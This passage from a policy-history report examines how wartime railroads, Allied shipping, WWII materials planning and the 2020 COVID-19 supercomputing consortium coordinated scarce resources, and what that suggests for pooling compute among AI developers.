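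McAdoo then hired experienced railroad executives to run the lines, after making them give up their company posts. The Railroad Administration therefore had much the same expertise as the Board, but its managers no longer answered to the companies. The owners also had less reason to resist, because the Federal Control Act of March 1918 guaranteed them operating income up to their average for the three years to June 1917. Payments came to about $945 million a year, and a company still received its guarantee if its traffic went to a rival.

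The Railroad Administration could ignore shippers' choice of route and send freight to less crowded ports. It abolished the daily charges for borrowed cars and had those cars repaired at whichever workshop was convenient. It could make one company open its tracks to another. Financial History reports that the Baltimore and Ohio used two competitors' lines to move more than five times as much freight between two Pennsylvania towns as it could have moved on its own. The government could also lend railroads money, raise their rates and settle their workers' wages, none of which the Board could do.

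The government's most useful new tool may have been the permit. The Board had tried to load and move cars as fast as possible, but loading a car quickly doesn't help if nobody can unload it. Under the permit system, a railroad could accept a shipment only after the Car Service Bureau had checked that the receiver could take it promptly. For exports, that meant waiting until a ship would be available. The system began with war freight and later covered other goods. The Board had seen the need for something similar, since it was starting a plan to control freight from its point of origin when the government took over.

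Financial History credits the Railroad Administration with reallocating 850,000 cars and turning the shortage into a mild surplus by November 1918. The *Railroad Administration Survey Report* records that daily deliveries of ordinary export freight to North Atlantic ports rose from 1,055 carloads in April 1918 to 1,651 in September. These improvements are large, but the figures don't show what the Board could have achieved under the same conditions.

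Dixon's figures for the whole country are less favorable. The average freight car travelled 26.1 miles a day in 1917 and 24.9 in 1918, while the average load rose from 27.0 to 29.1 tons. If cars ran empty for the same share of miles in both years, the average car's daily ton-miles rose only about 3%. The Railroad Administration continued a campaign for heavier loads that the Board had begun. The Administration's main achievement was probably to send cars where they could be unloaded, which a national average doesn't measure well.

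### Was lack of authority the cause?

The railroads were in poor condition before the War Board existed. By late 1915, companies in bankruptcy were running 16% of the country's track. Many railroads had saved money by cutting maintenance and putting off buying new locomotives and cars. Regulators had refused some of the rate increases the railroads wanted, so in 1916 freight traffic grew by 32% but revenue by only 17%. Cunningham (1921), in *The Railroads under Government Operation. I*, describes the railroads as unprepared even for the traffic of 1915. In February 1917, before the Board existed and while the country was still at peace, more than 145,000 loaded cars were already stuck in the East.

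Authority to move cars did not provide more locomotives, and the war made every shortage worse. The army and navy took over coastal ships, which pushed more freight onto the rails, and some new locomotives and cars went abroad. The military drafted about 70,000 railroad workers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad War Board*. Exporters sent their goods to the usual few ports because nobody had properly coordinated trains with ships.

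More than 180,000 loaded cars were stuck by early November, before the severe cold, so the weather can't explain how the jam began. But the extraordinary winter helps explain why it then got so much worse. The average car's daily travel fell from 26.2 miles in November to 21.3 in December and 18.3 in January, the first full month of federal control.

Johnson blames the government for much of the coal crisis. In June 1917, mine owners agreed with the interior secretary on a maximum price of $3 a ton. Other officials denounced the price as too high, so buyers waited for a lower one, and in August Wilson set it at about $2. Coal production normally rose sharply in August as customers stocked up for winter. In 1916 it rose by 8.5 million tons over July, but in 1917 it rose by less than 1 million. The country entered the winter short of coal, so railroads had to deliver more of it in the worst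 weather.

Taking over the railroads didn't solve this quickly. McAdoo gave coal priority, but in mid-January more than 100 ships were waiting in New York without fuel. On January 17 the fuel administrator, Harry Garfield, ordered factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days and most businesses to close on a series of Mondays. He included essential factories partly to avoid arguments over which ones were essential. Johnson considers this needlessly drastic. McAdoo could have stopped the railroads from accepting other freight until they had moved the coal, but he didn't until January 23. So even a coordinator with nearly unlimited authority could fail to use it or use it badly.

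Writers disagree about whether the takeover was necessary. Dixon thought it inevitable and wise, mainly because the railroads also needed money, materials and peace with their workers. But he conceded that the railroads might have handled the traffic fairly well if Congress had suspended the antitrust laws and the government had encouraged cooperation. Lee blamed the pooling ban for the crisis and wanted railroads to be free to combine under the ICC's supervision. The historian Albro Martin, whom Johnson cites, argued that the railroads had declined before the war under years of government hostility.

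The main evidence that private operation could work comes from the Second World War. Railway Age's reviewer, who spent most of his career in public relations for the railroads' trade association, notes that the companies moved more troops and supplies than in the First World War, with fewer cars and less congestion. They did this without a federal takeover, but a 1920 law had by then given the ICC more authority over the use and movement of cars. The comparison is therefore better evidence against government operation than against giving a coordinator legal authority.

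Federal control also caused lasting problems. *The Railroads under Government Operation. II* (Cunningham, 1921) discusses weakened staff discipline, disputes over maintenance and the government's refusal to raise rates further in 1919. The car pool also left many cars in the wrong places. Normally about half of all cars were on their owners' lines, but after a year of federal operation just over a quarter were. Many coal cars that eastern railroads needed were in the West, and box cars needed for western grain were in the East. When the companies got their lines back in 1920, they abandoned most of the shared terminals.

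The takeover can't show how much difference authority alone made, because it also brought guaranteed income, public money and protection from antitrust law. A board that could have compensated railroads for lost traffic might have needed fewer binding orders. The ICC's alternative to government operation was to suspend the pooling ban, which would have tested this, but Wilson took over the railroads before anyone tried it.

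### Freight cars and chips

The railroads found it much easier to share spare equipment than to give up customers, and AI developers would have similar incentives. A developer might lend idle chips based on a promise, but it would be less willing to slow its own service so that a rival could serve more people. The priority tags show the risk of letting pool members label their own jobs as urgent, since a member loses nothing by using the label and every other member has to wait.

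AI developers have one advantage over the railroads of 1917, because they can pay each other for the use of their machines. Anthropic's lease of an xAI data centre, for example, compensated xAI without an order from a coordinator. A compute shortage would delay work, but it would be less likely than a rail jam to reduce the capacity of the existing system. A loaded freight car that nobody can unload takes up track and blocks the cars behind it, whereas a computing job can wait in a queue without occupying a chip.

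Chips are harder to share than box cars, however. They are more like the locomotives of the time, which companies had designed for the hills and curves of their own lines and had to inspect constantly. Dixon says this made locomotives impractical to pool in normal times. Secrecy is also an obstacle for AI developers. A railroad that carried a competitor's freight might learn who the customer was, but a company that runs a competitor's model may be able to copy it.

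## How did wartime shipping and materials coordinators use data and control?

Two later wartime efforts help separate the effects of data from those of authority. In 1918 the Allied Maritime Transport Council (AMTC) helped Britain, France, Italy and the United States decide how to use their merchant ships. It had unusually good figures but could give direct orders to very few ships. In the Second World War, by contrast, American production agencies could tell factories whose orders to fill first, but until late 1942 nobody reliably kept those orders within the supply of materials.

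### Why the first Allied shipping committee failed

By 1917, the Allies' worst shortage was of ships. German submarines and other hazards sank an average of 80 British ocean-going ships a month in the first half of that year, up from 24 in 1916, according to Salter's *Allied Shipping Control* (1921). By December, Britain, France and Italy had 18 million tons of shipping, down from 24.5 million before the war, and 5.5 million of the remaining 18 million was in direct war service. Salter ran ship requisitioning at the British Ministry of Shipping and then led the staff of the Allied Maritime Transport Council (AMTC), so he knew the subject firsthand but was also judging his own work.

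Britain had the most ships and lent some to its allies. In 1915 and 1916, about 600 British ocean-going ships were usually working for France and Italy, at several rates and without a common plan. When France ran short of coal, a mission would come to London, and British officials would guess whether France's need was greater than Britain's. In May 1916 the British cabinet tried to cap this help at its existing level. It had no figures on the three countries' relative needs, and the cap didn't last.

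The Allies set up two joint committees before the AMTC. The Chartering Committee of 1916 hired ships from neutral countries on behalf of Britain, France and Italy, so that the three Allies stopped bidding against one another. This slowed the rise in rates, but it didn't settle which country most needed the ships. The Inter-Allied Shipping Committee, which began in January 1917, was supposed to settle this by surveying all three countries' needs and planning the use of their ships, but Salter calls it "entirely ineffective".

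He gives two reasons. The three governments had not yet organised their own supplies well enough to know what they needed. The committee also included neither ministers who could commit their governments nor the officials who arranged ships and cargoes from day to day, so even a perfect plan would have needed other people's approval.

During 1917 the governments fixed much of the first problem. Britain came to control every voyage and cargo of its ships, and France and Italy extended their controls over ships and imports. By the time the Allies tried again, each country could keep a promise about its own fleet.

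### A council of people who controlled their own ships

At a conference in Paris in late 1917, some delegates wanted an international board with full power over a common pool of ships. The shipping committee rejected the idea. No government would let others outvote it on the ships that fed its people and supplied its army. A board member working far from home would also know too little about which supplies his country could safely cut.

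The three European governments appointed ministers already in charge of ships or supplies to the council, and the United States appointed a delegate. The council was formally advisory, but several of its members had the authority to carry out its advice. For example, if Britain's Shipping Controller agreed at a meeting to send more ships to Italy, he could give the order himself as head of his ministry.

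The council met only four times before the armistice of November 1918. An executive of four officials, one from each country, did most of the work between meetings. Salter thought it especially useful that they could discuss national plans early, before cabinets approved them and pride made them hard to change. *Experiments in international administration* (2015), a study of Salter's political thought, traces his later theories of international cooperation partly to this experience.

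The executive's main tool was a balance sheet of import requests and shipping capacity. Committees of experts, eventually 20 of them, covered goods such as wheat, steel and wool. Each committee combined the four countries' import requests and tried to hold them to a similar standard. Statisticians estimated how much the available ships could carry. The executive compared the two totals, asked for cuts and proposed how to divide the space. Each government then gave the orders to its own ships.

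The first balance sheet, in March 1918, showed that the Allies wanted to import 10 million tons more than their ships could carry. Because a ship could make several trips a year, another 2.2 million deadweight tons of shipping (a measure of how much weight ships can carry at once) would have closed the gap. But only Britain had cut its requests severely, and the sheet included no American figures. That month, Gay (1918), in *George I. Gay, Commissioner, Planning Division, to Raymond B. Stevens*, told the American delegate that the US Shipping Board had no statistical staff comparable to England's. As late as October, Stevens and Rublee (1918), in *Raymond B. Stevens, Vice-Chairman, United States Shipping Board*, reported new figures from Washington that had a major bearing on the shipping situation.

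The executive knew exactly which ships each country had, but could only estimate how much grain was on farms or in private warehouses. Officials also tended to ask for a little more than they needed, in case something went wrong. A compute pool would probably have the same difficulty, because counting a member's chips is easier than judging how badly it needs more.

The council made its largest decision in early October 1918. The executive estimated that Britain, France and Italy could import 72.5 million tons in the year to August 1919. It set aside 25.2 million for French and Italian coal and 7.5 million for raw materials, since cutting these would have freed few useful ships. That left 39.8 million tons for food and munitions. The food planners had asked for 27 million and the munitions planners for 22 million. Because harvests had improved, the executive proposed 22 million for food,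 slightly less than the year before, and the remaining 17.8 million for munitions. Munitions would have priority in winter, when food stocks were high, and food would have priority in spring if necessary. The council agreed, but the war ended six weeks later, before the plan could be tested over the winter.

### What the council achieved without command

Supplying coal to Italy was an early success for the council. Italy needed about 600,000 tons a month but had received only 440,000 a month in 1917, making up the difference from reserves that had now run out. Sending the extra coal from Britain by sea would have tied up nearly half a million tons of shipping. The council's staff planned a shorter route, in which French mines would send coal to Italy, partly by rail, and Britain would replace it with coal shipped across the Channel.

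From March to November, Italy received an average of about 595,000 tons of coal a month. French mines supplied only about 210,000 of this instead of the planned 350,000, because the German advance had disrupted the railways, so more coal than planned had to make the long voyage from Britain. Much of the burden fell on France, which received less British coal than in 1917 while giving some of its own to Italy. Its ports couldn't unload enough British coal, and there wasn't always enough to send. The council could find ships for the coal but not the miners or railway wagons that were also needed.

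Food shipments to occupied Belgium and northern France show why it mattered who was responsible for keeping a promise. In December 1917 the Allies jointly guaranteed enough ships for the food. The guarantee had no effect because no country had to provide any particular ship, and by April the relief service was close to collapse. The council then made its executive responsible, and Britain and the United States each agreed to carry a set number of cargoes. From June to November the service delivered about 92% of its programme.

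The executive also found exchanges that no country could have found alone. Italy was using fast passenger liners to carry food, while Britain and America were carrying troops in less suitable ships. Italy's liners took over some of the troops, and Britain carried more of Italy's food. American army cargo was bulky but light, so it filled ships before they reached their weight limit, while French steel reached the weight limit before it filled them. Mixing the two saved space equivalent to about 50,000 tons of imports a month. Pairing memory-heavy computing jobs with power-heavy ones brings a similar gain.

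The council had direct authority over about 500,000 tons of hired neutral shipping. It could have used these ships to help whichever country had the greatest shortage, but its members would have had to agree each time on which country that was. The executive avoided that decision by giving the ships to services that everyone agreed needed more, such as carrying coal to France and Italy.

The council's system for food was its most developed. By the armistice, the council had arranged enough ships to deliver 94.8% of the food that Italy was due from September to December, 97.8% of France's and 110.5% of Britain's. Salter presents this as a success, and it was one for a system that drew on several national fleets. But Britain, which had the most ships to lend, was also the only one of the three to get more than it was due.

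Britain's position also gave the council more power than it had under its rules. Britain could refuse to lend ships to an ally whose import plans it considered unreasonable. In March 1918 it made its help with wheat conditional on being satisfied with how the ally used its own ships. Salter says Britain mostly left this threat unspoken, but everyone knew about it. He expected the real test to come when the United States also had ships to lend and the two lenders had to agree. Instead, the United States needed its ships to bring over its own army, which 1914-1918 Online's *Sea Transport and Supply* puts at 2 million men.

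### Three American agencies, 1940 to 1942

The United States approached the Second World War with a weak coordinator and strengthened it in stages. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt revived the advisory commission of the Council of National Defense, which had asked the railroads to cooperate in 1917. The commission had no chairman, and each of its seven members advised him on a subject such as production, materials or labour. In January 1941 he created the Office of Production Management (OPM), which could put defence orders ahead of others. A law passed in May 1941 also let the president allocate materials that defence had made scarce.

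According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, Roosevelt created the War Production Board (WPB) on January 16, 1942, and it replaced the OPM later that month. A March 1942 law gave the WPB power to inspect records and added criminal penalties. The Defense Production Act later included many of these powers.

| Agency | What it could demand to know | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
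| Advisory commission, 1940 | Little without cooperation | Little; it advised the president and reviewed large contracts |
| OPM, 1941 | Mainly reports from companies that sought ratings or came under its orders | Whose orders came first, and limits on the use of scarce materials |
| WPB, 1942 | Reports, records and access to premises | Who got materials, and what factories could make with them |

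The WPB gave much of this power to the Army, the Navy and other buyers. It left military purchasing to them and let them issue many of the priority ratings, so the buyers who most wanted steel could rate the urgency of their own orders. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the American war administration, says the WPB later had to fight to recover control over production.

### How priority ratings lost their value

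A priority rating determined which orders a supplier filled first, but it didn't limit how much the buyers with that rating could order. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel plate a month. If the Army has top-rated orders for 50 tons and the Navy for 30, both get their steel and 20 tons remain for others. If the Army raises its orders to 90 tons and the Navy to 60, the ratings still put military orders ahead of civilian ones, but they don't show which 50 tons of military orders should wait.

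A higher priority rating moved a buyer's order ahead only until other buyers got the same rating. By 1942 so many orders had the top rating, A-1-a, that the Army and Navy introduced an AA series above it, with AAA for emergencies. Under the later rules, a factory with more AA-1 orders than it could fill at once had to fill them in the order they arrived. The Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launch while the Army waited for something it needed urgently, according to *Full Tide of War*.

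The deeper problem was that nobody had limited orders to what the country could make. In January 1942 the WPB added up that year's military programmes and got about $60 billion, but it thought industry could produce only about $40 billion. Industry beat that estimate by 10%, which still left a large gap. By October the programmes for 1943 had reached $115 billion, and the WPB's planners judged them impossible. Scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, closed briefly in the summer and autumn because materials had stopped arriving. Meanwhile, some shipyards had steel they couldn't use for 18 months, when the Navy badly needed escort ships to fight submarines.

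The WPB therefore had to get the armed services to cut their plans before any allocation system could work. The services had ordered far too much, even though they were all on the same side. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $45 billion in April to $31 billion in November, which was about what it received. *Full Tide of War* describes supply officers as energetic people who fought for their own programmes and gave little thought to anyone else's.

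### Asking 10,000 contractors

The WPB first tried to make a full count of material needs through the Production Requirements Plan. After a trial that began in December 1941, the plan became compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors in October 1942. Each contractor reported all the materials it needed, by month and by quarter. The WPB added up the reports and compared them with supply. It then told each plant how much it could buy, taking into account the plant's past use and stocks.

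This produced an enormous amount of paperwork. If 10,000 contractors each reported on 20 materials for each of three months, the WPB would receive 600,000 figures a quarter and would then have to decide how much of each material to give each plant. New contracts could also make the forms outdated soon after they arrived. Time magazine wrote that the plan had strangled "in its own red tape", and some large manufacturers and military buyers considered it unworkable. The reports were still of some use, because they revealed large stocks of material that companies didn't need.

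Plant reports also did not show what the material was ultimately for. U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* gives the example of New York Shipbuilding, which bought steel plate for ships, and General Electric, which bought steel plate for the turbines inside them. If the WPB asked each company what it bought, it got two separate figures, neither of which showed how much steel a battleship needed. If the government then cancelled a battleship, the WPB couldn't easily tell which plants should get less steel, or how much less.

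### Following one allotment of steel

In November 1942 the WPB announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, devised under its vice chairman, Ferdinand Eberstadt. At first the plan controlled only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that a government that directed these could steer most of industry. It divided them among the Army, the Navy and other "claimant agencies" that represented different users. *Full Tide of War* counts 12 of these agencies, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counts 14, including agencies for foreign aid and for civilians.

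Suppose the Navy wanted ten escort ships (the figures here are invented). The process began with a bill of materials, a list of how much of each metal went into one ship, including the metal in parts that other companies made. Bills were complicated enough that the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan; General Instructions On Bills Of Materials* (1942) ran to 26 pages. If each ship needed 1,000 tons of steel, the Navy would enter 10,000 tons for the escorts, add the steel for its other programmes, and send the total to the Board.

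The WPB's Requirements Committee compared all the agencies' claims with the expected supply and advised on how to divide it. Each agency received a single allotment for the quarter. If the Navy got less than it requested and could spare only 9,000 tons of steel for escorts, it had to settle for nine ships or take steel from another program.

The Navy then gave the shipyard an allotment of 9,000 tons and a schedule for nine ships. The shipyard might keep 7,200 tons for hulls and pass 1,800 to the turbine maker, which might keep 1,500 and pass 300 to a supplier of its own. Each company used its share to order steel, and the mills delivered it. The allotments followed the same path as the contracts, so the Navy could change a programme without the WPB having to work out which plants the change affected.

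Unlike a priority rating, an allotment could be used up. *Controlled Materials Plan*, the plan's official text, required accounting to prevent any agency from overdrawing its allotment. An agency could still exaggerate its needs when it applied, so the WPB had to examine the claims. But once an agency had its allotment, any steel it wasted on an early or unnecessary order left less for its other programmes. A compute pool could similarly give each member a fixed number of GPU-hours instead of letting it mark its jobs as urgent.

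### What steel allotments could not fix

The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and full effect in July, and lasted until the end of the war. It had to make exceptions for common products such as motors and valves, because a long chain of contracts separated them from the finished weapon, so the WPB dealt with their manufacturers directly. The boundaries of this class were sometimes odd. The rules of January 1945 included a wooden desk made with steel nails, because the nails were a controlled material, but not a desk made with screws.

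Parts were scarce as well as metal, so a shipyard might have all its steel but no valves. Before the winter of 1942–43, the WPB was already scheduling the production and distribution of some scarce parts, such as compressors. In February 1943 it set general rules for this scheduling and extended them to more parts, and in June it added a scheme to trace parts to the ships or tanks they were for. That scheme created another overload of data, and by February 1944 the WPB had simplified it because the paperwork took too long. A coordinator that allotted only chips might have similar trouble with shortages of memory, network equipment or electricity.

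*Full Tide of War* considers the whole system of controls an extraordinary success. The Controlled Materials Plan probably deserves only part of the credit. War production had already risen sharply in 1942, and it peaked in 1943, the year the plan took effect. The cuts to impossible programmes also came before the plan and would have eased shortages under almost any system. The plan probably helped mainly by directing metal to better uses, which total output doesn't measure well.

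### How much authority did the figures replace?

The AMTC and the Controlled Materials Plan ended up with a similar structure. A central body compared total supply with total demand and divided the supply into a few large shares. Each share went to an organisation with authority to divide it further, such as a national shipping ministry or the US Navy. Neither central body had to know everything about every ship's cargo or every factory's work. The Production Requirements Plan had come closer to trying to gather that much detail.

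The AMTC needed its members' consent to settle the shares, although Britain could press them by withholding ships. The WPB could settle shares without consent, but in practice it often had to bargain with the armed services. The AMTC is therefore good evidence that a coordinator can manage without the power to command its members, but much weaker evidence that nobody needs such power, because each government could command its own shipowners. An AI pool could copy the AMTC's approach only if the companies' representatives controlled their companies' compute and any cloud company that owned the machines agreed to cooperate.

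A coordinator needs more than the right people, since the railroad executives of 1917 also ran their own lines. It needs more than the right information, too. In May 1941, Roosevelt made Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, Petroleum Coordinator. Ickes could gather data on oil from the industry and the government, and about 20 agencies had to tell him in advance about plans that might affect supplies. But he could only recommend action. If drilling was wasting steel that pipelines needed, he had to ask the OPM to stop it.

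Ickes's office surveyed the industry and helped plan larger fuel supplies for aircraft and for the Allies, but it had long disputes with other agencies over prices, rationing, railway tank cars and steel. In December 1942 Roosevelt gave Ickes stronger powers, though the WPB kept control of materials and another agency kept control of prices. Ickes's influence was much like the AMTC's, but the agencies he advised had less reason to agree with him. Each had its own duties, and while Britain could withhold ships, Ickes had nothing comparable to withhold.

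The priority ratings had the reverse problem. The government could legally make factories obey the ratings, and factories mostly did, but 100 tons of steel still couldn't fill orders for 150. Authority became more useful once the WPB had cut the programmes and gave permission to buy only as much material as existed.

### Would any of this work without a war?

A pool of AI developers would start without two things that made wartime cooperation easier, a common enemy and public money. The Allied governments could accept a smaller share because a defeat for one threatened them all, while a developer that gives up compute may lose customers to the developer that receives it. Governments paid shipowners for the use of requisitioned ships, and American factories that gave up civilian work usually had military orders to replace it.

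Salter largely agreed with the first part of this objection. He thought fear of defeat had supplied a motive that peace could not, and later events support him. In November 1918, Britain proposed turning the AMTC into a general economic council. The United States preferred to end the wartime bodies, and the AMTC soon lost most of its influence. By March 1919, port delays and other problems had made ships about as scarce as in the worst period of the war. The council still had experienced staff and good figures, but its members no longer wanted to plan their imports together.

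The best reply is that a common enemy wasn't enough to secure cooperation either. The Inter-Allied Shipping Committee failed mid-war, and the American armed services nearly stalled their own production while fighting on the same side. Better organisation made a large difference in both cases. A pool could also pay members for the compute they give up, which is easier than recreating the fear of a common enemy.

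This reply shows that a good system helps people who already want to cooperate, but not that it can make them want to. The wartime methods would therefore suit AI developers best in an emergency that threatened all of them, or where a member gave up only compute it could spare. If pooling put a lasting limit on their own research, they would need another reason to stay, such as payment, a binding law or a supplier that could withhold chips as Britain could withhold ships.

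## What did the supercomputing consortium of 2020 show?

The closest peacetime precedent for a compute pool is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. In March 2020, American agencies, universities and technology companies, some of them direct competitors, offered scientists free time on their supercomputers through the consortium. It supported more than 100 research projects, although its members had no contracts with one another and it couldn't give them orders. This is good evidence that a coordinator can share out donated compute without legal authority. But the members were helping outside scientists, and a company gives up much less by doing that than by helping a rival.

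### A pool in a week

By early March 2020, several supercomputer owners were already offering help separately. The National Science Foundation had opened Frontera, the fastest supercomputer on a university campus, to COVID-19 researchers, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft were starting their own schemes. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* how they and others replaced these offers with a single point of access.

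IBM began discussing a joint effort on March 11. It spent the following weekend consulting the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which ran the world's two most powerful supercomputers. On March 17 IBM's research director, Dario Gil, took the plan to the White House. The president announced the consortium on March 22, the first proposal arrived on March 24, and the first project started on March 26.

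The founders saved time by not negotiating contracts. Instead, each member agreed to a short statement of intent to provide computing and expertise free of charge, take part at its own risk, and not try to restrict the others. The founders also borrowed XSEDE's system for handling proposals. XSEDE, a National Science Foundation project, already dealt with nearly 2,000 requests for computing time a year.

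The consortium started with about 300 petaflops and later passed 600. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. By October 2021 it had 43 members, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House plan for a permanent successor. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, NASA, and supercomputing centres in Japan, South Korea and Europe. Together their machines had about 50,000 GPUs. xAI's Colossus 1 has about four times as many, all newer.

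### From proposal to machine

Researchers applied through one website. Scientists from many organisations assessed how much each proposal could help against COVID-19, whether the method was feasible, whether the work needed a supercomputer, whether the team knew how to use one, and how much computing time it would take. A second committee, with members from the organisations providing the machines, then matched approved proposals with suitable computers. Researchers could ask for a particular computer.

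Finally, the researcher had to go through the host's usual approval process, the only stage that required a signed agreement. The organisers expected the process to be slow, but hosts gave the requests priority and typically took a day or two.

A project could therefore fail if the reviewers rejected it, the matching committee found no machine for it, or the host declined to admit the researcher. An executive board chaired by Gil had the final say on the consortium's own decisions, but no contract let it overrule a host. Conflicts with hosts were probably rare, because their representatives could object before the matching committee assigned a project.

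The consortium knew little about its members' spare capacity. The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's website gives a final total of 603 petaflops, but it lists most machines at full size. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accounts for 200 petaflops. If the consortium had a tenth of Summit's time, 20 petaflops would be a fairer figure. Japan's Fugaku is an exception, since its entry counts only the roughly 89 petaflops that its operators deployed early for COVID-19 work, about a sixth of the machine's eventual peak. Google, IBM and Microsoft listed the types of cloud machine they were offering but not how many.

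The organisers couldn't work out a better total because they never connected the members' machines to a common accounting system. XSEDE had one, but Brase and colleagues say there was no time to integrate it. They think it would have made matching easier and shown how much compute the projects used. The consortium could manage without these records because members decided for themselves what to offer.

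### What the projects achieved

The consortium's reviewers had considered more than 180 proposals by the time of the White House plan and more than 200 by early 2022. The consortium supported 114 projects in total. By the end of 2021, these projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products.

Some of the results were practical. A group at the University of Tennessee used Summit and Google's cloud to predict which compounds might block the virus. In later laboratory tests, three approved drugs made the live virus less infectious, and two of the group's compounds went into clinical trials. Researchers at Duke University used Microsoft's cloud to simulate air flow through a ventilator, so that patients with different lung resistance could share one. They then applied to the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorisation. A group in San Diego published county-by-county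 forecasts of demand for hospital beds on a California state website.

The counts don't measure how much computing time the projects used or whether any patients benefited. They also don't show how many projects would have found computing time without the consortium, since several owners had opened their machines before it existed. Brase and colleagues, who had an incentive to present their work favorably, call its near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". The projects closest to patient care did worst. Their teams had less experience with supercomputers, trouble getting patient data, and few links with the people treating patients.

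More compute would not have solved most of these problems. An AI pool could have a similar problem if it lent chips to outside safety researchers who had no access to the models they wanted to test.

### What the missing agreements cost

The statement of intent had no terms for protecting trade secrets or dividing intellectual property, so the consortium supported only open, publishable research. A drug company couldn't use it to study a compound it wanted to keep secret. Brase and colleagues think this probably made the consortium less useful for private work on treatments. The National Science and Technology Council adds that a pool limited to open research could not help with many other emergencies, such as cyberattacks or threats to critical infrastructure. The same restriction would exclude most of the work frontier developers do with their chips.

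The council reports that providing free computing time for COVID-19 research also delayed unrelated projects, because members moved machines and staff from other work. It doesn't estimate the delay, but it worries that such diversions could harm the country's long-term competitiveness. There was no agreement about compensation, so the machines' usual users bore the loss.

The organisers also regret not involving the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency sooner. Earlier contact could have directed more computing towards patient care and the spread of the disease. The delay was probably due more to haste than to the missing contracts, since the organisers could have called these agencies without contracts. But agreements prepared in advance would have settled whom to call and what data they could share.

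The informality also had a large benefit. If the founders had tried to settle intellectual property terms before starting, they could easily have missed the first months of the pandemic. The obvious solution is to negotiate the terms between emergencies, and the council's plan was an attempt to do that.

### A reserve for the next emergency

The council's plan, published in October 2021, proposes a National Strategic Computing Reserve for pandemics, hurricanes, chemical spills and other crises. One of its models is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of civilian aircraft that the American military can call on in a crisis.

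A permanent programme office would recruit owners of computers, software and data, sign agreements with them in advance, and write the criteria for starting and ending an activation. A separate federal body would approve each activation, and the office could ask that body to act in a crisis that met none of the criteria. The office would hold an exercise at least once a year. During an emergency it would review proposals and match them with machines, much as the consortium did, but it would also collect data on how much compute the projects used.

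The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and software to link the members' machines another $2 million. The reserve would also need extra capacity, worth about 20% of what an agency invests in computing each year. For an agency that invests $500 million, that would be $100 million, or 25 times the cost of the office and software together.

The extra capacity could also serve as payment. The reserve would buy it for a federally funded computing centre, which could use it for its own work in normal times. In return, the centre would promise a much larger share of its machines in an emergency. Suppose a centre has 100 units of compute, the reserve buys it 20 more, and it promises 60 in an emergency. It normally has 120 units to use, a gain of 20, but in an emergency it has only 60, a loss of 40. If emergencies take up a fraction p of the time, the centre's average gain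 is

20(1 − p) − 40p = 20 − 60p

The centre gains from the offer if emergencies take up less than a third of the time. The consortium accepted requests for about 25 months, until May 2022. One emergency of that length every ten years would take up 21% of the time, so on these invented numbers the centre should accept.

The plan is less clear about what happens if an owner refuses to deliver. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a consortium member that makes supercomputers, told the government that providers should not be able to opt out when their machines matched a need. The council's proposal includes commitments but no penalty for breaking them. It also doesn't fully resolve the problem of secrecy. The council wanted the reserve to support sensitive and commercial work, yet it still expected the reserve's users to release their data and code to the public.

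### Willing agencies without permission to lend

The reserve's first exercise took place on August 21, 2024, nearly three years after the council recommended at least one a year. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes how 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, discussed two imaginary disasters, a large leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. For the eruption, they considered the situation one week after the event and then six months after it.

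The participants had not settled what the reserve was for. FEMA has more than a dozen emergencies in effect at any time, too many for the reserve to respond to them all, but participants thought that limiting it to crises on the scale of COVID-19 would be too restrictive. They were unsure whether the reserve should help with immediate decisions, such as planning evacuation routes, or only with research. The answer would affect what kind of compute it needed, since evacuation planners can't wait for a committee to review proposals.

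Participants expected legal permission to be a bigger obstacle than technology. With enough effort, engineers could connect different agencies' systems fairly quickly, but getting authority to share them could take months, even during a crisis, and might require action by Congress or the president. NASA, for example, would need emergency authority to open its machines to people who weren't already users. The Defense Department's supercomputers are open only to its own users with security clearances. Participants also wanted authority to move emergency jobs ahead of existing work.

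These agencies were willing to help but weren't sure they were allowed to. A law could fix that by permitting owners to lend compute, without giving the coordinator power to take it from those who refused. AI developers could have the same difficulty if their leases or competition law prevented them from sharing chips. An agreement among willing companies would then fail because the companies, rather than the coordinator, lacked the necessary authority.

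Participants disagreed about whether agencies should sign agreements with one another or with the reserve. Ten agencies would need 45 agreements if each signed with every other agency, but ten if each signed only with the reserve. A single agreement with the reserve might be harder to write, however, because it would have to cover every kind of user and emergency.

Cohen and Patel described the reserve as not yet operational. The exercise left out private companies, though staff from Google, IBM and Microsoft attended a federal workshop in March 2025. The DECIDE workshop (2025) still found a "clear need to create and establish" the reserve, and it recommended a coordinating body and regular exercises, perhaps twice a year.

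The reserve has a pilot office within NITRD, the federal programme for computing research. According to NITRD's profile *Ann Schwartz*, the office's first manager is responsible for developing and carrying out a plan for its structure, policies and procedures. In early 2026, NITRD still described the office as an initiative "to envision a pathway" to rapid computing access, and the latest activity it listed was the March 2025 workshop. The office's members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, but not FEMA, the Centers for Disease Control or any company. NAIRR, which supports researchers outside emergencies, got an operations centre in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

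The organisers built a working consortium in less than two weeks during an emergency, while more than four years of planning without an emergency had not produced a working reserve. Negotiating in advance is sensible, but agencies have little reason to hurry when nobody needs the compute yet.

### Donated research time and rivals' chips

The consortium showed that competitors can pool compute. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft compete for cloud customers, yet all four joined and let a common committee review projects. Five of the ten projects that Brase and colleagues highlight ran at least partly on these companies' machines.

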